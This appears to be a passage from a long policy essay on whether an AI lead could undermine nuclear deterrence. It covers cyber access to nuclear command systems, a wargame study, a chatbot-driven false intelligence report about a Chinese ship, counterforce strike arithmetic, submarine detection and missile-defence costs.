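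However, AI could weaken the distinction between what can be shown and what must stay hidden. A state that knows of only one flaw in a rival's network has to hide it, but if its AI found new ones every week, it could use up one or two in a demonstration and keep the rest. Each flaw would then be less unique in Green and Long's sense. The state's threats would be easier to believe, but repairing the flaw it had been shown would reassure the rival less, since it would expect there to be others.

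### Why nuclear command systems are harder targets

Many nuclear command networks have no connection to the internet. Isolation helps a lot but doesn't guarantee security. Stuxnet got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which was also isolated. Redundancy is probably the stronger protection. If a government can send a launch order by five independent routes, and an intruder has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 per cent. To reach the 99 per cent that an attack requires, the intruder would need about a 99.8 per cent chance on every route.

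The routes may not be fully independent. If all five use the same software, one flaw could defeat them all, so Lindsay recommends a mixture of different systems as well as duplicates. Mixed systems are harder to run and connect, and a poorer nuclear state may not have five routes.

An intruder can also lose secret access when defenders replace equipment or install updates for unrelated reasons. If access has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each month, it has only a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year. The intruder could renew it, but would risk being caught each time. A temporary communications blackout would also achieve little by itself. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used CANOPY WING without also striking the Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would have restored their communications and expected an attack to follow.

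Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and they start with an advantage because they have the plans of their own systems and can search them openly. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for all customers. In June, after the shutdown, more than 100 security specialists and executives wrote that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. If they are right, a trailing state can do much of the defensive work with models it already has. The order also cut off allied defenders, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so even an ally of the leading state can lose access to its best tools.

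These defences make a successful disarming attack much less likely, but they do less to remove suspicion. A government that searches its command system and finds nothing may have no intruder, or one too skilled to be detected. If it finds a flaw, it has to consider whether someone else found it first, and a better search may reveal dozens of them. Confidence could therefore fall for a while even as the system becomes safer. Preparations that don't depend on the suspect network avoid this problem. A government that has placed sealed orders in a submarine's safe knows the crew can retaliate even if an intruder has silenced every transmitter at home.

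## How people act when they hold or fear secret access

A government with secret access to a rival's nuclear command might become bolder, and the rival might panic if it suspects an intruder. Neither idea can be tested against history. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University who designs wargames, notes in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* that nobody has yet seen a cyber threat lead a state to use nuclear weapons. So she and two colleagues put people in an imaginary nuclear crisis, gave some of them secret access, and recorded what they planned to do.

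### The International Crisis Wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results of a game played by 580 people in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, took the region over and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. For each crisis, each team chose from sixteen possible actions and wrote a plan, and the players then explained their choices in a survey.

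The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had an exploit, a cyber tool that was highly likely to disable Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. The second had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State held such a tool against them. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same words, with the same uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

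The researchers tested three competing hypotheses. The first was that fear of a vulnerability might push teams to fire nuclear weapons early, or to loosen control over them so that an intruder could not block a launch. The second was that uncertainty about cyber weapons might make teams more careful. The third was that having an exploit might make teams overconfident and lead them to attack.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
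|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six of these teams had only an exploit and three had both an exploit and a vulnerability. If exploits made no difference, the chance of all nine falling in the two exploit groups would be about 1 in 500, so the exploit probably did make nuclear use more likely. The gap between six teams and three could easily be luck, as could the gap in alerts in the first crisis, which was about four teams per group. In the second crisis, 81 per cent of all teams went on alert. The rate was almost 90 per cent among teams with an exploit and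 lowest among teams with only a vulnerability.

The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams described a plan to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack against its nuclear command, and about half of those added other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Most teams wanted only to restore the old border, but one exploit-only team planned to attack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and make Other State surrender.

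### Confidence, fear and restraint

None of the teams with a vulnerability and no exploit fired first. If fear caused preemption, they should have done so while they still could. Among their players, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

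This restraint kept the game from going nuclear, but it could also hurt a real state in the same position. The players held back partly because they thought their weapons might not work, which is the effect an intruder would want. A leading state that saw its rival react this way might conclude that secret access gives it leverage, and demand more.

Vulnerability had a less consistent effect on teams that also held an exploit. In the first crisis, these teams used their exploit about half as often as the exploit-only teams, so fear of retaliation seems to have deterred some of them. In the second crisis, nearly all of them used it. One team wrote that it had to assume an intruder was already in its command system, and would therefore attack Other State's system to buy time. If real governments behave the same way, mutual vulnerability would deter attacks on nuclear command systems in minor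 crises but not in the worst ones.

Schneider and colleagues think the players who held an exploit were overconfident. Overconfidence is hard to prove here, because the instructions said the exploit would probably work and the game never revealed whether it did. Attacking wasn't obviously irrational in the second crisis, because a state that fears an imminent nuclear strike can accept much more doubt about whether its attack will work.

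The better evidence of overconfidence is that players read the same information differently depending on whom it favoured. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although the instructions said it was unclear how to do so. The same uncertainties seldom stopped teams with an exploit. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command after reading on a sheet that they had no access to it. They may have got the idea from the sheet, although the information on it should have led them to rule out the attack.

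Even so, nine in ten teams did not use nuclear weapons in a crisis designed to be on the brink of nuclear war. One team overruled and "impeached" its head of state for wanting to use them. The researchers see this as evidence that the nuclear taboo is still strong. Fear of retaliation could also explain the teams' restraint, since Other State had a full nuclear arsenal, unlike the hypothetical Iran in the surveys where most Americans approved of a nuclear strike.

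### Giving up control of the weapons

Some vulnerable teams turned to predelegation, or to systems that would launch nuclear weapons without a human order. In the first crisis, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability planned to let lower commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell Other State about this. A team with only a vulnerability wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

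Announcing such a plan could deter an intruder, which the Soviet Union's Perimeter system could not do because it was secret. But once a government adopts such a plan, a cyberattack, or a computer fault that looks like one, could start a nuclear war.

The teams never played against each other, so the game could not show what would happen if one of these teams met a team with an exploit. Many players used the exploit because they thought it less escalatory than other attacks, but a government that used one for that reason could start a nuclear war. Suppose that 80 per cent of governments with an exploit would use it in a severe crisis, and that one in ten vulnerable governments had ordered nuclear retaliation for such an attack. Both would happen in 8 per cent of severe crises, about the rate at which teams chose to use nuclear weapons. The one in ten is a guess, because the researchers quote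 plans for predelegation and automation without giving a rate for each group. A public warning would also deter some intruders.

The hypothesis that fear causes preemption therefore fails for nuclear first use, although fear did lead some teams to loosen control of their weapons. The hypothesis that uncertainty causes restraint fits the teams that feared an intruder and had no exploit of their own, but not the teams with an exploit, which faced just as much uncertainty. Misplaced certainty best explains how the teams with an exploit behaved, provided that their certainty really was misplaced.

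### How far the game can be trusted

The researchers made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave and they wanted any effect to show. If even a severe vulnerability did not cause nuclear first use, a milder one probably wouldn't either. But leaders with a weaker exploit might be much less aggressive than these players, especially if their advisers told them it would stop only some of the rival's missiles.

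The teams played without an opponent, so the game measured their plans rather than how a conflict would escalate. One exploit-only team planned to disable Other State's nuclear command and then give it three hours to withdraw, but the game did not test what Other State would do after the deadline. Many teams still wrote plans that depended on the other side's next move, and some saved the exploit for later, so they were not treating the game as a single turn.

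The game gave both sides equal forces, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying a leading state. When the researchers asked players how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40 per cent said they would have used more cyber operations in either case. Players in a vulnerable position might also have been less restrained. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) suggests that it would take little for a state like North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it doubted its command system. Our State had a strong conventional army and could leave its nuclear weapons unused, but a much weaker state might not think it had that option.

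Four to six people playing for three hours only roughly approximate a government. Few real cabinets, for example, could impeach a president that quickly. Fifty-six per cent of the players described themselves as senior professionals, but only about 15 per cent were cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that experts in the two fields played the crises very similarly and differed mostly in the details. That makes the mixed expertise less worrying, but it doesn't show how a real president would behave.

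### The record of real cyberattacks

Real cyber operations have seldom made crises more violent. Schneider reviews studies of large sets of cases, studies of hacking during conventional wars, other wargames and survey experiments, and all of them support this conclusion. In some crises, cyber operations may even have had a calming effect by giving governments a way to act without violence.

Researchers have offered several explanations. Most cyberattacks do little lasting physical damage. Exploits are also hard to build and maintain, so they are poorly suited to making threats. Schneider told The Record she suspects that cyberattacks provoke less emotion than bombs. The victim has to work out what failed, whether it was an accident and who was responsible, which gives anger time to fade.

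This record and the wargame are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The record largely covers how victims respond to an attack, and the game's vulnerable teams were also restrained. The aggression came from the teams with an exploit. The record also includes no known case of a state shutting down another's nuclear command. A government that tolerates attacks on its banks, or even on its uranium centrifuges, may react very differently if it thinks it is losing the ability to retaliate. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary hacking will start a war, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear command.

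### Network structure and escalation

Schneider argues that the effect of a cyberattack depends heavily on how the victim has built its network. She distinguishes three ways a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy. Inadvertent use is also a decision, but it grows out of a conventional war in a way neither side planned. Accidental use happens without a decision, for example because of a misunderstood order or a failed safety device.

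Her argument draws on percolation theory, which studies how many parts a network can lose before it stops working. The internet survives the loss of many machines because it has so many small nodes and so many routes between them. A network with a few large hubs can collapse after losing one or two. Schneider combines this with whether a state's nuclear and conventional forces share a network:

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
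|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Nuclear only** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Suppose B sends all its nuclear orders through one bunker used for nothing else. A knows that disabling the bunker would stop B from sending orders to its nuclear forces. The danger is that this may make A confident enough to try a deliberate first strike.

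If B commands its tanks and aircraft from the same bunker as its nuclear forces, A has a reason to attack that bunker in a conventional war. A may only want to stop the tanks, but the attack also disrupts B's nuclear orders. B then concludes that A is disarming it and uses its nuclear weapons while it can, even though neither side went to war intending a nuclear conflict.

B could instead spread both jobs over fifty small, connected sites. A could no longer expect to disable them all, and no single site would be a valuable target. But B's own officers might not know which sites their nuclear warnings depended on, so a minor attack on a supply network could corrupt a warning and cause a disastrous mistake. B could avoid this by building fifty sites for nuclear orders and another fifty for everything else, but that would cost far more and be slower to use.

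A state can therefore swap one danger for another. Moving the tanks' commanders out of the bunker removes a cause of misunderstanding but gives A a cleaner target. A trailing state with little money may be able to afford only a few hubs, and a leading state would be most confident of defeating such a network.

Real nuclear forces often combine several of these designs. The United States once relied on a few satellites for missile warning, and those satellites did little else. It now has many more sensors, which also serve conventional forces, so losing one matters less. But much of their data goes to a few processing centres, which are valuable targets in any war. Governments also let only a few people order a launch, to prevent a rogue officer from starting a nuclear war. Schneider considers these command posts both the most dangerous targets and the hardest for hackers to reach.

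The table lists hypotheses without estimating how likely each outcome is. The wargame gives some indirect support to the deliberate-use box, since teams with a tool that could shut down a whole command system were the ones that attacked. In her article, Schneider argues that the most likely and most dangerous attacks are those that corrupt data and cause an accident, but on the Texas National Security Review podcast she said that, judging by past wars, deliberate escalation is the most common path. Both could be true, because most wars start on purpose, but shutting down a nuclear command system is much harder than feeding it bad data.

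She illustrated the data problem with her first job as an Air Force lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s. She watched a screen for signs of a North Korean invasion and had to call the general if she saw one. When a suspicious dot moved south, a more experienced colleague could tell her that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so she could ignore the dot and still trust the rest of the screen. She said that with today's mass of sensors, she would have to believe all of the data or none of it.

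### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely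 at the report and found the mistake.

The evidence comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, quoted from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Seizing the ship would certainly have angered China, but a war would have required several more bad decisions.

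Intelligence agencies can also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. The accusation infuriated China but did not lead to war.

AI seems to have made the 2026 mistake easier to miss. Commanders would probably have questioned a chatbot's guess more than a document in the format they were used to trusting. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes studies that found similar problems elsewhere. Researchers at Wharton reported that people who use chatbots spend less and less time checking the answers. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot made its users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

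Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot always recognises them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent cargoes. It would flag about eleven ships in every 1,000, only one of which would carry nuclear parts. An officer who hears that the system is 99 per cent accurate might easily conclude that a flagged ship is almost certainly guilty.

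In this case, armed forces came close to a dangerous operation because they were too sure of a false report, not because they feared an attack. As far as is known, nobody had secret access, so the case is not a test of the wargame. But an intruder who had altered the cargo data could have produced the same false report on purpose. The officials caught the mistake because they had time to check the report before troops boarded the ship. Officers who receive a false missile warning might have only minutes to check it.

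## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A disarming strike is a counterforce strike so thorough that the victim can no longer retaliate on a scale the attacker would find unacceptable. No state has tried one against a nuclear-armed rival. If a lead in AI made such a strike practical, the leading state could threaten its rivals' survival without much fear for its own. Otherwise, a trailing state could still destroy the leading state's cities, even if it fell far behind in every other kind of power.

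### What a disarming strike has to do

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, according to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. An attacker knows where missile silos are, but they are hardened, so destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Silo crews can also fire sooner than the crews of any other nuclear force. Mobile launchers (large trucks carrying missiles) and submarines rely on hiding. Both are easy to destroy once found, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

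The attacker has to destroy all of these at almost the same time, because any it leaves for later may already be in the air. Many nuclear states plan to launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale notes that one fired from a submarine on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. The attacker then has to intercept any weapons that survive.

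Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before it could launch. This is probably right, but a leader has little reason to risk such an attack in peacetime. In a crisis, fear of being attacked might push a leader to strike, but the rival would probably have already moved its launchers out of garrison and sent its submarines to sea.

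### Three hundred warheads

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, and the attack destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 300(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰. If *p* is 95 per cent, 15 survive on average, and the attacker has about one chance in 5 million of destroying them all. If *p* is 99 per cent, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5 per cent. The attacker needs a *p* of about 99.8 per cent to have a better than even chance of destroying all 300.

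Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed rival depends heavily on the size of the rival's arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) estimated that China had about 350 deliverable warheads and expected the number to double within a few years. The Pentagon projected that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. North Korea has around 50, by common estimates.

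| Chance of destroying each warhead | 50 warheads | 300 warheads | 1,500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 survive on average; 8% chance of none | 15 survive; 1 in 5 million | 75 survive; practically zero |
| 99% | 0.5 survive; 61% | 3 survive; 5% | 15 survive; 1 in 3.5 million |
| 99.9% | 0.05 survive; 95% | 0.3 survive; 74% | 1.5 survive; 22% |

Missile defence can make up for a less thorough strike. If the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead and the defence stops 80 per cent of those that survive, each warhead has a 1 per cent chance of getting through (20 per cent of 5 per cent). That is the same as destroying 99 per cent with no defence. An attacker that achieved both 99 per cent destruction and 80 per cent interception would have about a 55 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether.

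The assumption of independence fails if one event can determine whether many warheads get through. Suppose the attacker relies on disabling the rival's command system, and this has a 95 per cent chance of working. If it works, no warhead launches. If it fails, crews launch 60 of the 300 before the attack reaches them. On average three warheads get through, as in the 99 per cent case. But the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 per cent to 95 per cent, and it now has a 5 per cent chance of being hit by 60 warheads. In the 99 per cent case, it would rarely be hit by more than seven. A submarine carrying 60 warheads creates the same kind of gamble, because its warheads all survive or sink together.

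A shared weakness is therefore the attacker's best hope of complete success, but it is very hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a missile fails less than 1 per cent of the time, engineers would need about 300 test shots without a failure. They could run those tests against a dummy silo, at great expense, but nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's whole arsenal even once. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that the attacker could not try its malware on the real command network either, because the attempt might look like the start of a strike. It would have to practise on a model, which would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about a very secret system.

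### Accuracy, sensors and faster science

Hardening has already lost much of its value. According to Lieber and Press's brief, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If shots are independent, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo required 49 warheads per silo in 1985 and requires two now. For 200 silos, the total has fallen from 9,800 warheads to 400. The real numbers would differ somewhat because one explosion can disrupt the next warhead, but the improvement is very large and did not depend on recent AI.

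Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that hiding nuclear weapons also protects them less than it used to. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get their data to commanders much faster.

AI could help most by analysing data, since American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more than human analysts can examine. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training an image-recognition system. Finding launchers sooner also reduces the area an attacker must hit. A launcher last seen ten minutes ago and driving at 60 kilometres an hour is somewhere within about 310 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is 36 times as large. Roads and terrain would limit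 where the launcher could go, but an attacker who loses track of it for an hour could need far more warheads to be sure of destroying it.

AI might do more to help find submarines by advancing the science of detection than by improving data processing. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the technology would be where planners had expected it to be in the 2130s. The last of the US Navy's twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on patrol, and the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's life. One possible advance is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make extremely sensitive detectors of a submarine's magnetic field easier to use at sea.

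Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, writing that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses him as a leading example of what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first state to build such AI could neutralise its rivals quickly and cheaply. Aschenbrenner's argument rests mostly on how capable the AI would be. Pimpale's is easier to check because he names the satellites, drones and interceptors a state would have to build.

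### The cost of interceptors

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side must pay to neutralise it. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend far more than the attacker. If AI cut the leading state's cost to $100,000 per interceptor while the trailing state's missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors would become cheaper than building missiles.

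Pimpale expects this because aerospace companies spend heavily on desk work, much of which AI could do. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. Components can also cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects the necessary automation in the mid-2030s, but software already looks likely to be automated sooner.

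However, these figures do not support a hundredfold fall in price. If research, administration and sales became free, production would still take 31 to 51 per cent of the original budget, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Cutting the total to a tenth would also require production to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Mass production and cheaper components might achieve that, but building factories and conducting test flights would still take money and time, however good the designs were.

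Decoys reduce the share of warheads that a missile defence can stop. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If 15 single-warhead missiles survived an American first strike, the United States could fire about three interceptors at each, and one or two warheads would probably get through. If each missile also released nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, 12 or 13 warheads would get through.

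Cheap interceptors would not solve this by themselves. If each shot has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, the defence needs six shots for a 99 per cent chance, which would cost $600,000 at Pimpale's lower price of $100,000 per interceptor. If the missile also carries nine decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead, it needs 60 shots, or $6 million. At $10,000 per decoy, the trailing state would add only $90,000 to the cost of its $1 million missile. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but Winter-Levy points out that a rival who knows it is being watched can alter its missile tests to mislead the system.

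Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. Satellites keep moving, so only a small share would be close enough to any launch site at a given moment. Pimpale thinks the attacker would need about 100,000 interceptors. Before launch costs, they would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each and $10 billion at $100,000 each, so the plan depends heavily on interceptors becoming cheaper.

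Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a small bomb into a rival's territory in advance.

### Hiding, finding and deception

AI can help a state hide its weapons as well as find a rival's, as Edward Geist of RAND has argued for years. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning, contrary to the promise that AI would let commanders see everything on the battlefield. Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception, according to a review of the same title (Karadeniz, 2025).

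In another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explains why Geist thinks extra sensors will not remove the uncertainty. Some of their data will be wrong, sometimes because of deliberate enemy deception. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and cannot get that theory from the reports themselves.

Geist also argues that the computing needed to combine all the data grows faster than the supply of computing power. This argument is less convincing because, as Lin notes, the problem is intractable only in the worst case, and a real search for mobile launchers may be much easier. An approximate answer also takes far less computing, but an attacker who needs to find every launcher cannot accept much approximation.

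The hider has a more practical advantage in testing. It can try out nets, decoys and jammers on its own launchers, use its own AI to search for the launchers, and keep whatever works. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures the hider has chosen. Testing is useful even if the hider's AI is weaker than the attacker's, though a much weaker AI might miss a decoy that the attacker's could identify.

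Many countermeasures need no AI. Lalwani mentions putting netting over roads and building vehicles that look like launchers. If an attacker has to fire five warheads at the area around each of 100 launchers, it needs 500 warheads. Nine convincing decoys per launcher would raise that to 5,000, which is more than any state now deploys. Driving faster also helps because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in, though it also makes a crash more likely.

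An unforeseen invention could overcome the obstacles to disarming a nuclear-armed rival. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony that Jim Mitre gave to the US Senate in 2025, lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" among the dangers of very advanced AI. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", but as RAND describes it, the strike would disable the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack, not its missile silos and submarines.

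Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that such weapons would be as decisive as people expect. He writes that AI would have no reliable way into a system with no outside connection. That is a bit too strong, since Stuxnet reached such a system, but an attacker who must be nearly certain of success would need a reliable way in. He also points out that intelligence cannot remove every gamble from war. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 worked, but the Allies could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might identify the best plan available, but that plan could still fail. Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), advise the United States not to count on an overwhelming first-mover advantage, and to invest in resilience and in ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

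### Whether submarines can stay hidden

The dispute about physics is mostly over submarines. Both sides agree that accurate warheads can destroy silos, and that no attack can destroy some targets, such as command bunkers 700 metres underground, although an attacker might still cut a bunker's communications. If even one missile submarine is likely to survive, attacking the other targets is hardly worth attempting.

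Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and shipping and the ocean itself distort it or drown it out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. An attacker would need over a million listening drones to cover the ocean if each could detect any submarine within ten kilometres.

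Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space instead. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect, and certain lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found, which would take far fewer drones than covering the whole ocean. According to Lieber and Press's brief, the US Navy at times tracked every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War.

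The specialist evidence is against him for now. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that of the technologies people expect to expose submarines, only the use of AI to process passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez considers that improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) had already raised a similar objection in *New Era or New Error?*, arguing that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable.

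Sanchez's study is better evidence about known technologies than Pimpale's proposal is. It is weaker evidence about "the coming decades" if AI makes science several times faster, because decades of ordinary progress could then take a few years. But faster science would not necessarily favour the side hunting for submarines. It could also produce quieter submarines and better decoys, and a rival can already imitate a submarine by playing recordings of one through underwater loudspeakers.

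### How quickly each side can build

Winter-Levy frames timing as a race between how fast AI gives one state a military advantage and how fast its rival adapts. If the rival adapts more slowly, its weapons may be vulnerable for a time, even if it could eventually protect them.

Pimpale estimates that in two to five years, a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop the ability to disarm its rival. He acknowledges a limit to how much AI can speed up research, because at some point it has to wait for people to run experiments. Suppose a weapons programme spends six years on design and four on building and testing. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the programme still takes just over four years. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to speed up building and testing.

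The rival would probably notice tens of thousands of new satellites, and it could produce nets and decoys much faster than the leading state could produce a satellite constellation. The leading state might disguise its weapons, for example by hiding bombs in what looks like an orbital data centre, but a single spy could expose them.

Software is a more serious problem for the rival. A better model could locate many more launchers in images and signals the leading state already has, and the rival would not know it had to adapt. But the leading state's generals would still need time to check the results and plan the attack, and the launchers might have moved by the time the president made a decision.

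### How much retaliation a leader would accept

People who agree about the technology may still disagree about whether a strike is feasible, because they would accept different amounts of retaliation. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing division among nuclear strategists. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is of little use, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

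Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, gave the example of an attack that destroys 295 of a rival's 300 missiles. If the attacker cares only about how many missiles hit it, and the rival may be about to fire all 300, attacking is the better choice once the attacker puts the chance of that above 5 in 300, or about 1.7 per cent. But if the first five missiles would do half as much harm as all 300, because they would destroy the largest cities and bring down the government, the attacker would need to think a full attack more likely than not. Neither calculation includes the people the attacker would kill.

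Some strategists, described as "optimists" in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, believe that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, since a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put an attacker off. They are probably right in peacetime, but less so once a leader expects to be attacked.

The national leader would also have to believe the AI. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that a system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country's largest cities on a claim nobody could fully verify. A president might trust a system that had been right in every exercise, but none of those exercises would have included the real enemy's latest deception.

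### Dominance below the nuclear level

A leading state that cannot disarm its rival may still achieve what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. This seems more likely than a successful disarming strike. Subnuclear dominance would require better drones, cyberweapons and intelligence, but the leading state could miss some targets and still achieve it.

Suppose A leads B in AI and both claim the same reef. A's drones sink B's patrol boats, and B has no conventional way to stop them. B could threaten nuclear war, but few people would believe it would risk its cities for a reef. If B values the reef at 5 and puts the loss from a nuclear war at 1,000, it should accept no more than a 0.5 per cent risk of war to keep the reef. If A then tries to overthrow B's government, and B's leaders value keeping it at 500, they would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. A can therefore coerce B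 over reefs and fishing grounds, but it has to be much more careful about anything B's leaders consider vital.

Wealth and technology do not seem to remove this limit. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea. Neither advantage has given the United States much control over Russia or North Korea on the issues those countries care about most. In such disputes, greater wealth does not easily offset the advantage of a rival that cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war.

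The leading state might not win every conventional fight either. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each time one side has improved its drones, the other has invested in jammers and nets. Modern armies destroy equipment so quickly that even a much better drone force would depend on how fast its factories could replace losses. He expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and badly prepared ones, but to give less of an advantage against an advanced military that lacks the most capable AI.

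A state could also dominate one nuclear rival completely and another only below the nuclear level. Lieber and Press expect technology to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, and the figures for arsenals of 50 and 1,500 warheads support this. But even an attack that destroyed every North Korean warhead would leave North Korea with thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul.

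## What a trailing state does as the gap widens

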